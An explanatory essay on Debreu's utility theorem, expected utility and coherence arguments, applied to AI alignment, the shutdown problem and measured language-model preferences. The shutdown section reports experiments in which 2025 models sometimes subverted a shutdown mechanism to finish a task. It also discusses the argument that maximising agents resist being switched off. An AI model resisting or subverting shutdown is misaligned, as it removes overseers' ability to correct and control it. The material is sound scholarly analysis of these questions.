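Debreu's theorem also applies when the options are lotteries. A lottery on n outcomes is a list of probabilities (p₁, …, pₙ) that add up to 1. The set of these lotteries is connected and second countable, so every complete, transitive and continuous preference over them has a continuous utility function V(p). This function need not be the expected value of a utility function on the outcomes.

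For example, let V(p) = Σpᵢ². With two outcomes A and B, certainty of either scores 1² + 0² = 1, while an even chance of each scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Someone with this preference does not mind which outcome occurs but wants to know in advance. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a similar person, who ranks lotteries by the probability of their most likely prize. Such a person might find several holiday destinations equally good and want to prepare for the right one.

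The preference violates independence. Since A and B are equally good, independence requires an even mixture of A and B to be as good as an even mixture of B with itself, which is B. But the mixture scores 0.5 and B scores 1. No strictly increasing transformation of V can turn it into an expected value, because the mixture would still score lower than B, while an expected value would give them equal scores.

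Others may prefer the uncertainty. In slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, a diner wants the chance of steak to be as close as possible to ½, and so prefers an even chance of steak to no steak. Mixing each of these equally with certain steak turns the even chance into a chance of ¾ and no steak into a chance of ½, so the diner's preference reverses. This ranking is also continuous, and is the exact opposite of the ranking by Σpᵢ², since with two outcomes Σpᵢ² = ½ + 2(p₁ − ½)².

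Under expected utility, each set of tied lotteries lies on a straight line in the triangle, and these lines are parallel. Under Σpᵢ², each set lies on a circle around the triangle's centre. Completeness, transitivity and Debreu's continuity condition allow both patterns, but independence rules out the circles. Adding independence therefore takes us from a continuous utility function over lotteries to expected utility.

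Many people's choices violate independence. Osborne and Rubinstein report the answers of 7,932 students to two questions. The first was a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. The second was a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain. The lotteries in the first question are those in the second, each mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so independence requires someone with strict preferences to choose the same prize both times. But 44% chose the $4,000 lottery in the first question and the certain $3,000 in the second, while 5% did the opposite. Osborne and Rubinstein see nothing wrong with the 44%, and say they would make the same choices. Such people can still have complete, transitive and continuous preferences over lotteries, and hence a continuous utility function, but they cannot be maximising expected utility.

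Debreu worked on cardinal utility separately. In *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects* (1959), he considered the special case of gambles with two equally likely outcomes.

### From ranking to averaging in alignment research

In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) ask when an AI system could safely make decisions such as setting tax rates. They start with each individual's preference over states of society and, citing Debreu, write that a complete, continuous and transitive preference on a topological space has infinitely many continuous utility functions. They state no countability or connectedness condition on the space, although the theorem needs one. The omission is harmless if a finite list of quantities describes each state.

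That step combines the individual utilities into a measure of social welfare, such as their average or their minimum. Berdoz and Wattenhofer then call an AI system aligned if it always takes actions that maximise expected social welfare, with future welfare discounted. Their main theorem shows that for any chosen distance ε, there is a policy within ε of the maximum, provided the system can predict the effects of its actions accurately enough. Since ε is in units of welfare, the guarantee depends on the scale of the utilities.

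The paper acknowledges that Debreu's theorem leaves open whether utilities are measurable and whether we can compare them between people. The answers determine which measures of social welfare are possible. If utilities are not comparable between people, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies whether they are ordinal or cardinal, and no social ranking meets all of Arrow's conditions. Adding up utilities requires a cardinal scale with a common unit for everyone. The paper treats the choice among these assumptions as a philosophical question outside its scope.

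They also assume that everyone reports utilities between the same minimum and maximum, but note that this does not make the utilities measurable or comparable. For example, the first two scales in the table both run from 0 to 4 but lead to different choices. In a society of one person, average welfare is that person's utility, so an aligned system would choose an even chance of A or C over B on the first scale, but B over that gamble on the second. Debreu's theorem does not determine which option the system should choose. The definition needs utilities that reflect how people compare risks, and a way to compare utilities between people.

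Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, find a related problem in language model training. Developers commonly ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better, and train the model on the answers. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and model B makes small stylistic improvements on two others. Model B gives the better response on two of the three prompts, but a developer may reasonably prefer model A.

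Whitfill and Slocum assume that the developer's preference over models is complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfies independence. They prove that no algorithm given only comparisons between responses to the same prompt can select the most preferred model for every such preference and every set of available models. The proof uses two models, each better than the other on one prompt. Two developers agree about the responses to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their comparisons are identical, so the algorithm selects the same model for both and is wrong for one of them.

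Developers still don't have to ask for numbers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived cardinal utility from simple comparisons between lotteries, and how a developer weighs different prompts could also be inferred from enough comparisons between whole models. But Whitfill and Slocum estimate that one such comparison could take a person weeks. Lotteries over responses to a single prompt would not provide the missing common unit across prompts, because the two developers in the proof agree about those lotteries as well.

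Whitfill and Slocum use money as that unit. They hired five people to state how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected over 25,000 judgments. They then compared a standard training method, direct preference optimization, with a version that uses the stated amounts. In a small experiment, the models differed on only three prompts, so people could judge each model as a whole. The version with amounts favoured the model people preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for the standard method.

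The evidence from full training runs is weaker. Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, with each method and tested the results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with those of GPT-4. The version with amounts won 5.9% of comparisons and the standard version won 3.8%, but Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for either. On held-out examples, the two versions chose the preferred response about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting the examples by the stated amounts widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%.

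Using money as the scale assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person, so that an improvement worth $5 is exactly as good as five improvements worth $1. It also relies on amounts that participants stated but never paid, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that this makes little difference. Whitfill and Slocum then divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This rescaling is harmless for one person's utilities, but pooling the results treats a typical difference between responses as equally important to everyone. In a separate check, the participants agreed with one another only about 67% of the time.

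Independence is an assumption here too. It lets Whitfill and Slocum score a model by adding up the expected value of its responses over all prompts. A developer who judged models by their worst possible response, as the pessimist judges lotteries, would violate independence. Such a sum could not represent that developer's preference, however much data on willingness to pay were collected.

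## Testing the argument that a coherent AI agent has a utility function

Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI rely on the claim that a capable enough agent will have a utility function. The usual support for this claim is a *coherence argument*, which holds that agents that do not maximise expected utility risk choosing strategies that are worse by their own lights. In steps, it runs:

1. Capable agents avoid self-defeating choices, such as paying to end up where they started.
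2. An agent that avoids such choices has coherent preferences, meaning that they are complete and transitive and satisfy the other axioms of expected utility.
3. An agent with coherent preferences has a utility function.
4. The agent therefore acts as a maximiser, pursuing goals, gathering resources and resisting attempts to switch it off.

Writers on AI usually cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Leonard Savage's theorem or the complete class theorem, and rarely cite Debreu's. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026), an explainer, uses the first two as its examples and does not mention Debreu's. Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies for acting on observations. A policy is *dominated* if another does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some.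 The theorem states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every state a positive chance.

Debreu's theorem could support only the part of step 3 that moves from an orderly ranking to an ordinal utility function. It gives no reason to average utilities over uncertain outcomes. It also assumes completeness, so any doubt about whether capable agents have complete preferences affects it as much as it affects the other theorems.

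### Completeness and money pumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, presents the case for coherence in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In his example, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge. The diner has mushroom again but has lost a penny. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*.

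Inconsistent exchange rates cause similar losses. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better to make no trades.

These examples give an agent a reason to avoid cycles, but not to rank every pair of options. A diner who prefers both onion and mushroom to pineapple, but cannot compare onion with mushroom, has no cycle that someone could exploit.

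The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems usually cited shows that agents with incomplete preferences are exploitable. Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's involves exploitation. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The exploitation argument therefore depends heavily on the money pump for completeness.

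The student in the earlier example cannot rank a career in medicine against one in music, even when medicine comes with a slightly higher salary. The student has an offer of medicine at the higher salary, can swap it for music, and can later swap music for medicine at the ordinary salary. Neither swap replaces an option with a worse one, so the student might accept both and end up in medicine at a lower salary than the original offer. A student who regarded music as exactly as good as medicine at the ordinary salary would refuse the first swap.

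Thornley replies that the student's preferences permit both swaps but do not require them. The student can follow a rule of never choosing an option strictly worse than one already turned down. Having given up the better-paid medical career for music, the student would then keep music rather than swap it for the lower-paid medical career.

Thornley argues that this rule blocks every money pump for completeness and never forces an agent to act against its preferences. The argument assumes that strict preference is transitive, and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gives up X, knowing that it will then choose between Y and Z. It would do this only if at least one of them, say Z, is not worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires the agent to choose Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than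 Y, but then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, which contradicts the assumption that it is not.

### Representing incomplete preferences with several utility functions

No single utility function can represent an incomplete preference, because any two numbers are comparable. A set of functions can do it if we let x ≿ y mean that every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. Two functions are enough for the student:

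| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, higher salary | 3 | 2 |
| Medicine, ordinary salary | 2 | 1 |
| Music | 1 | 3 |

The better-paid medical career scores higher than the other on both functions. Music scores lower than both medical careers on u₁ and higher on u₂, so it isn't comparable with either. The consumer who requires at least as much of both foods has the same kind of preference, with the quantities of rice and beans as the two functions. Each function is ordinal, and we can rescale one without changing the other.

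Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a machine can learn more than one utility function from a person's choices. They simulated a person with two utility functions who could select more than one option when none was better on both. From 100 choices among 60 options, their algorithm estimated both functions, up to a change of scale. They also model a person who must pick only one option. If that person weighs the two functions slightly differently each time, their choice between incomparable options will vary, and they will look inconsistent even though they are reasonable. The researchers therefore see a basic flaw in training language models on forced choices.

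John Wentworth and David Lorell reply to Thornley in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023). They argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can often gain by making them more complete. We can picture the agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. Suppose the committee has an even chance of receiving either of two offers. One would raise u₁ by 3 and lower u₂ by 1, and the other would raise u₂ by 3 and lower u₁ by 1. Whichever offer arrives, the member who would lose vetoes it. If the members agree in advance to accept either offer, each gains 1 on average. For these offers, the agent then chooses as if it were maximising u₁ + u₂, which ranks every pair of options.

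The reply identifies a real but limited incentive. It relies on average gains, so each member needs a cardinal utility function, which Debreu's theorem does not provide. The agent could also accept this plan because it is better on both functions, and still leave other pairs of options unranked. An observer may find it hard to tell this agent from one with complete preferences. If the agent can randomise among plans, any plan that no other plan beats on both functions maximises some weighted sum of the two, so an agent with complete preferences could also have chosen it.

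### Lexical priority for shutdown

An agent with complete and transitive preferences may still have no utility function if its preferences are not continuous. This matters for the *shutdown problem*, which is to design agents that shut down when told to, do not prevent or cause that instruction, and otherwise do their tasks well. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

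The first candidate utility function is the value of the agent's work plus a bonus for obeying the current instruction. If the work is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 11 makes every obedient option better than every disobedient one. A large enough bonus exists whenever there are finitely many options. But if the agent can do k such tasks by ignoring the instruction, the bonus must exceed 10k, and no finite bonus is enough for every k. An infinite bonus would also fail, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 7, so the agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

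Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*. The agent compares options by obedience first and considers the value of its work only to break ties. They propose that engineers build in the obedience layer and that the agent learn only the value of its work from human preferences. An agent that also learned obedience this way could acquire a fixed preference for being on or off if the training data did not record which instruction was in force.

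This proposal does not always rule out a real-valued utility function. Let c be 1 if the agent obeys and 0 otherwise, and let t ≥ 0 be the total value of its work. Then u(c, t) = c + t/(1 + t) represents the lexical ranking however many tasks there are, as a similar formula did for rice sold in whole kilograms. If we treat obeying and disobeying as separate points and give t its usual topology, the space is second countable and all the contour sets are closed. The ranking therefore satisfies Debreu's conditions, and u is continuous. The problem with many tasks arises only if the utility function must add the values of the tasks to a fixed bonus for obeying.

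Suppose instead that obedience comes in degrees, and an agent ranks plans first by their probability of compliance, which can be any number from 0 to 1, and then by the value of the work. If the work can have at least two different values at each probability, no utility function represents the agent's preferences, for the same reason as with lexicographic preferences on the plane. The agent would prefer a plan with a 99.0001% chance of compliance to one with a 99% chance, however much more useful the second plan was.

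Benavoli and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with the rule "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so an agent that followed the rule strictly might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. They consider shutdown easier to handle because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. Even with a clear instruction, however, an agent may be unsure whether a particular action will interfere with a later shutdown.

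An agent with a continuous range of such probabilities is a counterexample to the argument that an agent needs a real-valued utility function to avoid self-defeating choices. It ranks all its plans and can choose the best one whenever there is one. It never has to accept a plan that it considers worse than another, even though it has no utility function.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

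Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that we learn nothing about how an agent will behave just from knowing that it has a utility function. Shah writes, "All behavior can be rationalized as EU maximization", where EU stands for expected utility. For any agent, we can define a function that assigns 1 to the action the agent would take after each possible history and 0 to every other action. The agent always maximises this function. This is true even of a robot that only twitches, which has no apparent goal and no use for extra resources.

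Whether the diner's preferences are cyclic depends on what we count as an option. If the options are slices of pizza, the diner who pays to trade back to the original slice has cyclic preferences. If they are whole evenings, including all the trades, the diner may have wanted an evening with three swaps. The first of the five checks for Debreu's theorem was to name the options, and here that choice determines whether the theorem is informative. If the options are whole histories, some utility function fits any behaviour, but it can't predict that behaviour in advance.

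Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a coherent agent could logically behave in any way, but argues that some behaviour may still be more likely. On this view, coherence depends on whether an agent's behaviour fits its actual internal preferences, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function to fit the behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The assistant might have wanted this exact sequence of purchases. But if it really cares about money and gym access, and weighs them inconsistently, it has wasted money by its own standards.

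According to Grace, such waste could lead the agent to revise its own preferences, lead its designers to correct them, or allow more coherent rivals to outcompete it. Grace expects the revised agent to want roughly what it wanted before, with less internal conflict, and so to pursue its goals more effectively. Training could also make an agent more coherent, since a system rewarded for results loses reward by cycling between options. That argument depends on how developers train AI systems, and no representation theorem can establish it.

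Grace doesn't claim that this pressure must make an agent coherent. People still violate expected utility theory in well-known ways, despite a long history of evolution and culture. It is unclear whether the argument applies to a system without internal preferences.

A utility function also need not correspond to anything the agent calculates. Yudkowsky makes this point with the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. The administrator accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no options fall in between. A price of $510,000 or $590,000 per life would explain these decisions equally well, and the administrator may never have thought of either figure. Similarly, Debreu's theorem proves that a utility function exists, but not that the agent computes it, let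 alone aims for a high value of it.

### Measurements of language models' preferences

Whether AI systems have orderly preferences is partly an empirical question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of these outcomes, requiring an answer of A or B and varying the order of the two options. They fitted a statistical model to the answers in which each outcome has a normally distributed utility, which allows a language model's answer to vary when the same question is repeated.

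Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a narrower set of options. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, drawn from 170 combinations of expected return and risk. The two studies tested the following properties:

| Property | Mazeika and colleagues | Buchanan and Foster |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Larger models gave more decisive answers | Probability of answering from the menu: 0.758 to 1.000 |
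| Transitivity | Cycles in under 1% of sampled triples for the largest models | Share of consistent triples: 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | No direct test | All 12 models scored 1.000 on a test with finitely many points |
| Expected utility | Utilities of lotteries closer to expected values in larger models | No direct test |

The transitivity results are the strongest evidence of an orderly ranking. If a model chose at random between every pair, a quarter of triples would form cycles. Buchanan and Foster's models also always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative.

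Neither study tests completeness as Debreu's theorem requires it. A forced choice between A and B doesn't allow the answer that two outcomes are incomparable. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a proxy, but an even split between A and B could mean indifference or incomparability. A better test would improve one option slightly, as with the student's salary, and check whether the model then consistently chose it. Buchanan and Foster's measure is further from the axiom because it records only whether a model gives one of the permitted answers.

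Buchanan and Foster also found that several models almost always chose the same label when both options were the same portfolio. On a scale where 1 means both labels are equally likely, scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.836. The researchers corrected for this label preference in the other tests by averaging over both orders, so the high transitivity scores describe these averages rather than single answers. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the original two often changed the relative odds of choosing between them. This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

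Shah's objection applies to part of their method. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster prove that this is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to a fixed utility for each token and choosing the token with the highest total. The equivalence holds for every model that works this way, however erratic its preferences, so only comparing answers to different questions can provide evidence of a stable preference.

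In such comparisons, all 12 models were averse to risk, though the estimated strength varied almost fourfold. Buchanan and Foster also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to have two chosen levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale. On new portfolios, they measured 0.000087 and 0.00456. Developers can change this preference deliberately, at least in a narrow setting where the model answers with a single token and does no reasoning first.

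Mazeika and colleagues also looked for signs that models use their utilities. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Linear functions of a model's internal activity also predicted the fitted utilities, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the model contains information about the utilities, which the existence of a utility function alone does not show. But that information may not drive the model's choices, and up to 40% of the open-ended answers did not match the highest utility.

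The evidence for continuity is weaker than a perfect score suggests. Buchanan and Foster took portfolios a, b and c, where a model ranked a above b and b above c, and moved in small steps from c to a. The model passed if its choice switched from b to the changing portfolio somewhere among the points tested. Given its earlier ranking, its choice had to switch somewhere along the way, whether its preferences changed gradually or jumped suddenly. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that finitely many comparisons cannot establish the full continuity condition.

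A finite set of options needs no continuity condition, so continuity matters only if we extend the results to all possible portfolios. Any transitive ranking of 170 points in the plane is consistent with some continuous preference over the whole plane and with some discontinuous one. We therefore cannot determine from the measured choices which of these, if either, a model has.
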